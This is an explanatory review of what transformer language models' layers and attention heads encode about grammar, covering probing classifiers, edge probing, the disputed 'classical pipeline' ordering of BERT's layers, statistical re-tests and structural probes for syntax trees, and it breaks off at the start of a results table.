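# What the layers and attention heads of transformer language models encode about language, and how such findings are tested against chance

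## Layers, attention heads and probes

A transformer is a neural network that converts a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them in a fixed series of steps called layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use it. A language model learns by predicting the missing or next words in a text. Its training text does not label nouns, subjects or clauses, yet trained models handle a good deal of grammar correctly.

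Since about 2018, linguists and computer scientists have looked inside transformer language models for information about language. They ask, for example, which layer holds a word's part of speech, or whether some component links verbs to their objects. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax alone, some of which test only the models' output. Most studies of the models' internals examine either the vectors that pass from layer to layer, often with small classifiers called probes, or the attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

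### From words to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "United canceled the flight" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for BERT, a model from Google, has 30,000 entries, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues report in *BERT* (2018). Common words usually stay whole, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may break into several pieces. The example has four tokens, not counting the special markers that BERT puts before and after the sentence.

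The model then replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The embedding for "flight" is the same in every sentence. Since embeddings don't indicate word order, the model adds another vector for the token's position. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

Next come the layers, 12 of them in BERT-Base. Each has an attention part, which mixes information across tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes every token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

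hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The hidden state hₗ is the vector that the model holds for one token after layer l. Each layer adds its attention output aₗ and its feed-forward output mₗ to the previous hidden state, so hₗ equals the input embedding h₀ plus everything that the layers have added so far. The input embedding therefore remains a term in the sum at every layer, which makes almost any result about layers harder to interpret.

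### The attention matrix of one head

The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. BERT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how much token i should draw on token j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. It then turns each token's scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum.

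Suppose that for "canceled" a head computes the scores 1, 0, 1 and 3 against "United", "canceled", "the" and "flight". The exponentials are 2.72, 1, 2.72 and 20.09, about 26.5 together, so the weights are 0.10, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.76. The head mixes the four value vectors in these proportions, passes the mixture through an output matrix and adds the result to the hidden state of "canceled". Doing this for all four tokens produces the head's attention matrix, here with invented numbers:

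| Token | United | canceled | the | flight | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
| canceled | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 |
| flight | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

The softmax makes every row sum to 1, but the columns can have other sums. The column for "flight" adds up to 1.81 and the one for "the" to 0.30. A token with a high weight may still contribute little if its value vector is close to zero.

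### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on tokens to its left and right, as in the matrix above. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues achieved this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "canceled" would keep only its scores of 1 for "United" and 0 for itself, giving weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It would lose its strong link to its object, "flight", but "flight" could still draw on "canceled" because it comes later.

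The difference comes from how the two kinds of model learn. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to restore the originals from the context on both sides. A decoder learns to predict the next token, and if it could use later tokens, it would copy the answer.

The hidden state of a sentence's first word may contain a great deal about the rest of the sentence in an encoder, but it contains nothing about it in a decoder. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) therefore warns against reading a lower score in a decoder as weaker sensitivity to context unless the comparison controls for the word's position. A cleaner comparison needs models that are otherwise alike. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes the training of such pairs of encoders and decoders, which have identical configurations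 apart from the direction of attention and the training objective.

Decoders have largely replaced encoders in use because they generate text easily, but researchers have studied their internals less. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59% examined only models with two-sided attention, 28% only decoders, and 13% both. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and English is by far the most studied language. Much of what researchers in this field say about "language models" has therefore been shown only for BERT, an English encoder from 2018, and its relatives.

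### The properties that researchers look for

A word's *part of speech* is its grammatical class, such as noun or verb. "Book" is a verb in "Book me the flight" and a noun in "a good book". *Inflection* is the change in a word's form that marks features such as tense and number. "Walk" and "walked" are differently inflected forms of the same word, or lexeme, whereas "walked" and "jumped" have the same inflection but belong to different lexemes.

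A *dependency tree* links each word to the word it depends on, called its head (unrelated to attention heads). One word, the root, has no head. In "United canceled the flight", the root is "canceled". "United" depends on it as subject and "flight" as object, while "the" depends on "flight". In the invented attention matrix, the rows for "United", "the" and "flight" each have their largest weight on that word's head, and researchers look for such matches in real models. Universal Dependencies, the largest open community project for building dependency trees, has 37 types of link and nearly 200 annotated collections in more than 100 languages, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

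A *constituency tree* instead groups words into nested phrases, as in (United (canceled (the flight))). Here the noun phrase "the flight" is inside the verb phrase "canceled the flight". A constituency tree represents each phrase as a unit, whereas a dependency tree contains only words and the links between them.

*Coreference* holds between expressions that refer to the same thing, like "the flight" and "it" in "United canceled the flight before it left the gate". Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) include a textbook figure in which the attention for "it" at layer 6 falls heavily on "animal", the noun "it" refers to. The figure shows only one sentence, which is weak evidence about what a head does in general.

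A *discourse relation* connects the meanings of clauses or sentences. In "United canceled the flight. A storm had closed the airport", the second sentence explains the first, although no word such as "because" marks the relation.

### Probes and layer profiles

A probe is a classifier or regression that predicts one of these properties from a model's internal vectors. In the notation of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), f is the trained model, x is an input and fₗ(x) is the representation of x at layer l. The probe g maps fₗ(x) to a predicted label ẑ, such as "verb". Researchers train g on examples with known correct labels z, keeping f frozen, and then score it on examples held out from training. Belinkov points out that this score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the model.

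Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in this way, and their procedure is typical. They ran complete sentences from an annotated corpus through a model and, at every layer, saved the hidden state of each target word, taking the last piece where the tokenizer had split the word. They divided the words into training, validation and test sets. Then they trained a new probe for each layer and measured its accuracy, the share of test words that it labelled correctly. Plotting these scores against depth gives a layer profile, and the layer with the highest score is the peak layer. Because models differ in length (12 layers in BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), profiles often use relative depth. These are the accuracies for English inflection:

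| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |

Among these five depths, BERT-Base scores highest at 50%, but only 0.006 higher than at 25%. The profile is nearly flat, so "inflection is in the middle layers" would overstate the result. Llama's scores at 25%, 50% and 75% are within 0.005 of one another.

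Researchers use a significance test to judge whether such a gap is more than luck. The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect, for example that two layers would score the same on unlimited data. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value does not mean that the effect is large, so careful authors report the size of the effect as well. For example, Graichen and colleagues found that each step up in the digital resources available for a language is associated with about 7 percentage points more accuracy on syntactic tests (p < 0.001).

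Accuracy suits properties that have one label per word. The usual measure for dependency trees is the attachment score, the share of words to which the probe or parser assigns the correct head. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Book me the flight through Houston", a parser wrongly attaches "me" to "flight" instead of "book". It correctly attaches "flight" to "book" but gives that link the wrong type. Five of the six words have the right head, so the attachment score is 5/6. The labelled version also requires the right type of link, so that score is 4/6.

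Probes vary in power. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by one matrix and chooses the label with the highest score. A multilayer probe, or MLP, adds at least one intermediate step with a nonlinear function, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot. Li and Subramani used both, with 64 units in the MLP's intermediate step. For 768-number vectors and eight labels, for example, the linear probe has 6,144 weights and the MLP has 49,664.

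Researchers disagree about whether to prefer simple or complex probes. A larger probe may itself learn the linguistic task from the labelled examples, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, and its high score would then partly reflect that learning. But Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues' argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. The two camps are to some extent measuring different things, since a powerful probe is the right tool for testing whether the information is there in any form, and a simple one for testing how easily it can be read off.

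### What "the layer encodes syntax" can mean

The weakest reading of "this layer encodes syntax" is that syntax is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the layer's hidden states. A probe's score doesn't establish this without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. The simplest baseline is always guessing the most frequent label. Others are control tasks, which have random labels, and untrained models. A low score is not conclusive either, because the probe may have been too weak to recover syntax that was there.

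A stronger claim is that the model *computed* the information rather than inheriting it from the input words. In the table above, the probe on BERT-Base already reaches 0.934 at 0% depth, because the ending of "walked" indicates the past tense without any context. The embedding also remains part of the sum at all later layers. The rise from 0.934 to 0.977, which removes about two thirds of the probe's errors, is therefore a better measure of what the layers contribute. Forms that only context can separate, such as the infinitive in "to walk" and the present tense in "they walk", would be the best test, but Li and Subramani did not examine those separately. Syntax trees raise the same problem. "The" nearly always depends on a noun shortly after it, so a probe given only the words and their order can predict many links correctly.

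The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information when it predicts words. A probe alone is little evidence for this, because it is trained separately from the model and its score doesn't depend on the model's predictions. A hidden state can contain what Barez and colleagues call leftover information, which earlier processing produced and no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing it from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

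## Word and phrase properties across layers, and the claim of a fixed order

Before neural networks became dominant, programs for analysing text often worked as a pipeline. One component labelled the parts of speech, the next built a syntax tree, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked expressions that refer to the same thing. In 2019, two papers reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) located eight kinds of linguistic label in the layers, and *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) probed ten properties of sentences. Many researchers accepted the idea, but later tests have supported the start of this order much better than the rest.

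### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which an earlier paper, *What do you learn from context?* (2019), had introduced. The name comes from treating a linguistic analysis as a graph and having a probe predict its edges one at a time. In every task, the probe receives one or two spans (stretches of consecutive tokens) and chooses a label.

The poster by Tenney and colleagues uses the example "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board". Given the span "Pierre Vinken", the entity probe should output "person". Given "join" and "Pierre Vinken", the dependency probe should output "subject", and the semantic role probe should output "ARG0", the label for the one who acts. The other tasks cover parts of speech, constituents, coreference, semantic relations between nouns, and proto-roles, which are properties of a participant such as whether it acted on purpose.

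The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. BERT's weights stay fixed, and the score for every task is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

To locate a task, Tenney and colleagues did not train one probe per layer. They let each probe mix all the layers:

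h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here γ is a scaling factor and h₀ is the input embedding. The weights s are positive and sum to 1, and the probe learns them together with its other parameters. The *centre of gravity* is the weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ l·sₗ. A high value suggests that the probe draws mainly on high layers.

Their second measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The first has only the embeddings (layer 0), the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain Δₗ is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available. The *expected layer* is the average layer number weighted by these gains, Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ, starting from layer 1. It leaves out cases that the embeddings already solve and cases that the full model never solves.

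With invented numbers for a model of four layers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Layer × weight | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| Score with layers up to this one | 60 | 78 | 86 | 89 | 90 | |
| Gain | | 18 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Layer × gain | | 18 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 47 |

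The centre of gravity is 2.10 and the expected layer is 47/30, or about 1.57. Most of the gain comes from layer 1, although the probe's largest weight is on layer 2.

Five equal weights of 0.20 would give a centre of gravity of 2.00, almost the same as the 2.10 above. A value near the middle can therefore mean either that the information is concentrated in the middle layers or that it is spread over all of them. In the 24-layer BERT-Large, a flat profile has its centre of gravity at layer 12, so Tenney and colleagues also reported how far each profile departs from a flat one.

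### The results of 2019

In BERT-Large, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-Base showed the same general order. Syntactic labels were also easier to localise to particular layers. For semantic relations and proto-roles, the learned weights were nearly uniform across layers, and almost every layer added a small gain.

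The two measures gave different depths for the tasks. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics. A probe using only the embeddings got 89% of the part-of-speech labels right.

Individual sentences did not always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to "organisation" (the sports team) between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role probe had already labelled "toronto" as the thing smoked by layer 2 or 3. Tenney and colleagues, who called their work exploratory, interpret this as BERT using higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision. But the two labels come from separately trained probes, and the order in which they settled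 doesn't show that BERT used the semantic role to work out the entity type.

Jawahar and colleagues used BERT-Base and a simpler design, with a separate probe for each layer. Its input was the hidden state of the special marker at the start of the sentence. They sorted their ten tasks into surface, syntactic and semantic ones, and summed up the result as surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. These are their accuracies in per cent:

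| Task | Type | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 3 |
| Which word occurs | Surface | 24.9 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 6 |
| Top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 7 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Syntactic | 50.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 9 |
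| Number of the subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 6 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 7 |
| A noun or verb replaced | Semantic | 49.9 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | Semantic | 53.9 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 9 |

The surface tasks do peak in the low layers. But the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic ones at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, so the two groups are hardly separated. Many linguists would also call tense and number grammatical rather than semantic. Some profiles are so flat that the peak means little. For example, the score for tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12.

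A second experiment in the same paper fits the summary poorly. Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 short phrases with known types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, plus 500 other spans, and grouped their vectors automatically into ten clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the types on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Phrase type is surely a syntactic property, yet the match was best at layer 1, at 0.38, and fell to 0.19 by layer 12.

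### Statistical re-tests

Both groups had judged the order mostly by eye. Three years later, Niu, Lu and Penn tested it statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). For the ten sentence tasks they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of tasks and runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the predicted order). Tau was 0.596 for the peak layers, but dropped to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. It dropped because all 16 pairs of a surface task with another task in the table above are in the predicted order, while of the 15 pairs of a syntactic with a semantic task, only 8 are, with 3 reversed and 4 tied. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task a layer of its own, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, tau without the surface tasks fell to 0.049.

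Whether the eight edge-probing tasks followed the pipeline order depended on the measure. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with that order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), whereas the expected layer correlated very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues distrust the expected layer because it multiplies gains by layer numbers as if all layers were equal steps. They point out that every task gains most in one of the first four layers, and six of the eight in the first. A task gets a high expected layer mainly through many small gains in later layers. The flatness of a task's gains predicts its place in the pipeline almost as well as the expected layer does (r = −0.869).

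They also tried a measure that uses only the rank of each layer's gain, and it still correlated with the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). This partly supports the order, since tasks later in the pipeline benefit relatively more from late layers. However, the data do not establish a sequence of stages, because they fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information all being present in every layer, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

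Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc. For each sentence, a small recurrent network learns to distribute weight over the tokens at each layer, and a second step learns to distribute weight over the layers. These weights are part of the probe and are unrelated to BERT's attention heads. A classifier then predicts the label from the weighted mixture. They trained the probe on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds, which set its starting parameters, and recorded it after each of 30 passes through the training data.

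GridLoc's preferred layers were unstable. For the task with two swapped words, the preferred layer varied across test sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. In one run for the replaced-word task, the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass. Over all 600 records per task, tau was 0.503 for the full order and 0.134 for syntax against semantics. The records are not independent, since each run contributes 30, but the result agrees with the re-test of the older data. In both, the surface tasks are in the lower layers, and the other tasks cannot be told apart by layer.

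The preferred tokens were much more stable. In nearly every sentence the probe put its weight on the same token at all layers, and usually on one that made linguistic sense. For tense it was the verb or the piece carrying its ending, for subject number it was the subject noun, and for swapped clauses it was the conjunction between them.

Tree depth was the exception. The probe favoured prepositions in low layers (layer 3.2 on average), verbs in higher layers (5.0) and nouns in still higher ones (7.3). Niu and colleagues cannot explain how this relates to tree depth. But it is a problem for the pipeline, because words that differ only in part of speech should all belong to one stage, and here they are favoured at different layers.

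### The effect of distance

A task's depth also depends on the examples in the dataset. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, examined context length, the distance from the first to the last token that a prediction involves. This distance can be short, as in a two-word name, or long, as between a verb and a distant subject. They repeated seven of the edge-probing tasks on BERT-Base, confirmed the earlier measurements, and then computed the expected layer separately for short, medium and long examples.

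For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as Slobodkin and colleagues included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but they would appear to come later if all the dependencies in a dataset were long and all the names short. Varying the mix of lengths in each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. The data still exclude most of the 5,040 possible rankings, but 196 is far too many to support the claim of a fixed order.

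Jawahar and colleagues had seen a similar effect within a single task. Their probes predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, accuracy was already 90.9% at layer 1 and reached 95.7% at layer 8. With four such nouns in between, it was 20.0% at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. Subject-verb agreement therefore seems to emerge in later layers when sentences are harder.

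Word classes and syntactic links also don't look like separate stages in BERT's close relatives. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, studied RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and its multilingual sibling XLM-R. They averaged the hidden states of all words that the probe labelled as auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has done", and subtracted this average from the hidden states of ordinary verbs. In RoBERTa, this lowered the probe's accuracy on verbs by 53%, whereas subtracting random vectors changed little. Subtracting the verb average from auxiliaries lowered accuracy by only 11%. They also found evidence that parts of speech share information with the dependency links that typically go with them.

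To choose a layer for these experiments, Starace and colleagues compared layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, looking for high accuracy that dropped sharply when they subtracted a category's own average. In RoBERTa they chose layer 3 for both parts of speech and dependency labels. In XLM-R they chose layer 9 for both properties in English and Italian, but in Greek they chose layer 12 for parts of speech and layer 9 for dependencies, the opposite of the pipeline order.

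### Lemmas and inflection in newer models

All these results concern BERT and its relatives. Li and Subramani covered newer decoders too, though for only two properties of words. One is inflection, whose nearly flat profile in three English models appeared earlier. The other is the lemma, a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". They tested 19 models on English and smaller sets on Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for English lemmas at five relative depths:

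| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.755 | 0.808 | 0.763 |

In BERT and GPT-2 the lemma fades steadily. The larger decoders keep more of it, and three of them recover a little at 75%. Inflection stays between about 0.90 and 0.98 in all six models. The lemma's decline agrees with the low position of the surface tasks in BERT, since a probe can identify a word most easily near the input, but it doesn't test whether syntax comes before semantics.

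Even the early peak for lemmas has exceptions outside English. For Russian, probes on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.315 at the embeddings, 0.960 a quarter of the way through the layers and 0.696 at the last layer. French and German show the same early rise. This is probably due to tokenization. Li and Subramani probed the last piece of each word, and the embedding of a Russian ending is not enough to identify the word. The first layers add information from the other pieces. A small model trained only on Russian, with its own tokenizer, started at 0.896 and had no such rise.

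To check for memorisation, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes on them. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the accuracy on this control task. For lemmas, selectivity was low everywhere, never above 0.19 for linear probes on English. At Llama's embeddings it was −0.003, so the probe learned random labels just as well as lemmas. The design partly explains this, because a word form nearly always determines its lemma, so learning lemmas is much like learning an arbitrary list.

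For inflection, selectivity was far higher and tended to grow with depth. In BERT-Base it rose from 0.348 at the embeddings to 0.609 at the last layer, mostly because accuracy on the control task fell from 0.586 to 0.342. Inflection itself hardly became easier to decode. Control accuracy fell because deeper layers retain less information about the word's identity, which the probe uses to memorise the control labels.

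Halfway up BERT-Base, the multilayer probe (MLP) scored 0.808 on lemmas, against 0.665 for the linear probe. Its advantage was even larger on the random labels, so its selectivity was lower, at 0.069 against 0.134. Li and Subramani call the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's the linear separability gap. The gap was mostly negative, which they interpret as a sign that the MLP's extra power goes into memorisation. Turkish was the main exception, with positive gaps in several model families.

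MLP probes also failed in ways that would distort a layer profile. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP scored 0.075 on lemmas, while the linear probe scored 0.530. The layer evidently encoded lemma information, so the MLP's training must have gone wrong.

Li and Subramani also probed the attention output of each layer. In the middle layers, lemma accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the attention output, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full hidden state. Much of what a probe finds about a word in the middle layers therefore seems to be carried over from earlier layers or added by the feed-forward parts. When they probed two decoders, OLMo-2 and Pythia, throughout training, inflection was decodable almost from the start and changed little, while lemma accuracy declined.

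### Vector lengths as evidence without a probe

With a trained probe, it is always unclear how much of the result comes from the probe itself. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the vectors directly. Its findings favour a version of the order proposed earlier, although Penn co-wrote the 2022 critique.

Their measure relates the length of hidden-state vectors to their direction. They pick one token in a text and compute the cosine between its hidden state and that of every token. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. Then they fit a straight line that predicts each token's vector length from its cosine. The share of the variation in length that the line explains, R², is the strength of the "magnet". If vectors close in direction to the chosen token's vector tend to be long, the magnet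 is attracting. If they tend to be short, it is repelling, and its strength gets a minus sign.

Suppose that in "United canceled the flight" the cosines with "the" are 0.4 for "United", 0.6 for "canceled", 1 for "the" itself and 0 for "flight", and that the vector lengths are 4, 5, 2 and 7, in the same order. A line fitted to length against cosine slopes downward with an R² of 0.85, so "the" is a repelling magnet with a strength of −0.85.

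Liu and colleagues applied this to 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each, using BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. In the four decoders, tokens cannot draw on later ones, so they fed each paragraph in twice and measured only the second copy. All five models often had magnets with strengths of 0.7 to 0.8 in either direction. In early layers, the repelling ones were mostly function words, such as "the", "was" and "of". The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word was a function word or a content word reached 0.8 in these layers and declined in later ones.

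This extends an early grammatical pattern to four decoders without training a classifier. However, the pattern may not be syntactic. "The" is recognisable as a function word without seeing the sentence, and function words are by far the most frequent words, so frequency alone might produce the correlation. The magnets may also have a simple cause. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two directions account for most of the variation among hidden states. If one direction dominates, vectors with a large component along it will be both long and similar in direction, which is enough to create attraction. Liu and colleagues consider magnetism distinct from this kind of crowding, but they did not measure magnetism in an untrained model or in randomised vectors.

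They did test whether the magnets matter, in copies of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors of strong magnets (R² above 0.5) with zeros, choosing repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and attracting ones in layers 10 to 12. For comparison they zeroed an equal number of random tokens. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

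| Layer | Parts of speech: random tokens | Parts of speech: magnets | Sentiment: random tokens | Sentiment: magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the intact models were 91.5% accurate at tagging parts of speech and 94.9% accurate at classifying sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). The two figures are probably swapped, because otherwise removing tokens at layer 10 would have improved part-of-speech tagging.

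The contrast is clearest at layer 2, where removing the magnets ruined part-of-speech tagging but barely affected sentiment beyond what random removal did. Removing as many random tokens did less damage to tagging, so the number of vectors lost can't alone explain the result. But the early magnets are mostly function words, so the damage could come from losing function words rather than from losing magnets. A fair comparison would remove function words that are not magnets.

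The results at the late layers are weaker evidence than they appear. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy is identical to four digits whether magnets or random tokens are removed, and apparently equal to that of the intact model. Perhaps the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets to remove at those layers. Removing magnets does harm sentiment classification, but those magnets were often words like "stunning" and "compelling", which a sentiment classifier needs anyway.

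For a third task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, Liu and colleagues compared magnet strengths without removing anything. From layer 9 upward, the answer tokens were more repelling than the others, and at layer 12 this held almost without exception. Some separation near the output is unsurprising, because the model had been trained to pick out these tokens.

Liu and colleagues found the early pattern of function words in all four decoders, but ran every ablation on BERT because the doubled input makes the procedure hard to apply to a decoder's ordinary tasks. It is therefore unknown whether removing early magnets from Llama or Qwen would harm their handling of grammar more than their handling of meaning. It is also unknown whether the pattern exists in any language other than English.

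## Syntax trees recovered from hidden states

The probes described so far label one word, phrase or sentence at a time. A syntax tree connects all the words of a sentence, so recovering one is a more demanding test of whether hidden states contain grammatical structure. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method that most later studies build on. Using only a learned matrix, the method recovered approximate dependency trees from BERT and from ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer.

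### The structural probe

The method measures the distance between two words in a tree as the number of links between them. In "United canceled the flight", the links are United–canceled, canceled–flight and flight–the, so "United" and "the" are three links apart. These distances determine the tree, because joining every pair of words one link apart reproduces it.

Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the hidden states reproduce the distances:

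‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of words i and j at one layer, and d(i, j) is the number of links between the words in the syntax tree. B usually maps each hidden state to 64 numbers, so for BERT-Base it has 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights. Training fits a separate B for each layer by minimising the absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in sentences with known trees.

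The square on the left matters when a tree branches. If three words depend on one verb, each is one link from the verb and two links from the others. Unsquared distances can't match this, because three points at distance 1 from a centre can be at distance 2 from one another only if every pair is on opposite sides of the centre, which is impossible. Squared distances can match it. If the three words are one step from the verb in directions at right angles, the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) also reports that training on squared distances worked considerably better.

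To turn predicted distances into a tree, a program computes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can do this by repeatedly adding the shortest remaining link that does not close a loop. The table gives the true distances for the example and two sets of invented predictions:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
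| United – canceled | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| canceled – flight | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| the – flight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| United – flight | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| canceled – the | 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| United – the | 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

For prediction A, the program adds the–flight, canceled–flight and United–canceled, which form the correct tree even though five of the six distances are slightly off. For prediction B, it adds the–flight (0.3), United–canceled (1.0) and then canceled–the (1.2). All four words are now connected, so it never adds canceled–flight, and the verb is attached to its neighbour "the" instead of its object.

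Since a minimum spanning tree has no root and its links have no direction, the usual score is the undirected attachment score, the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. It is 3/3 for A and 2/3 for B. To recover the directions, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of Bhᵢ matches a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

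### Scores and best layers

For comparison, Hewitt and Manning ran the probe on ELMo's input embeddings, which do not depend on context, and on two simple ways of mixing those embeddings across a sentence. They found no matrix that recovered trees well from any of these. The examples in Hewitt's post come from layer 16 of 24 in BERT-Large. In some of them, the subject and verb are close in the tree even when several nouns separate them in the sentence, although the rest of the tree contains errors such as a link between "the" and a verb.

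Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, repeated the procedure on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with annotated syntax trees. In three of the models they trained a separate probe after the attention part and after the feed-forward part of every layer. These are the best scores:

| Model | Type | Layers | Best layer | Undirected attachment score |
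|---|---|---|---|---|
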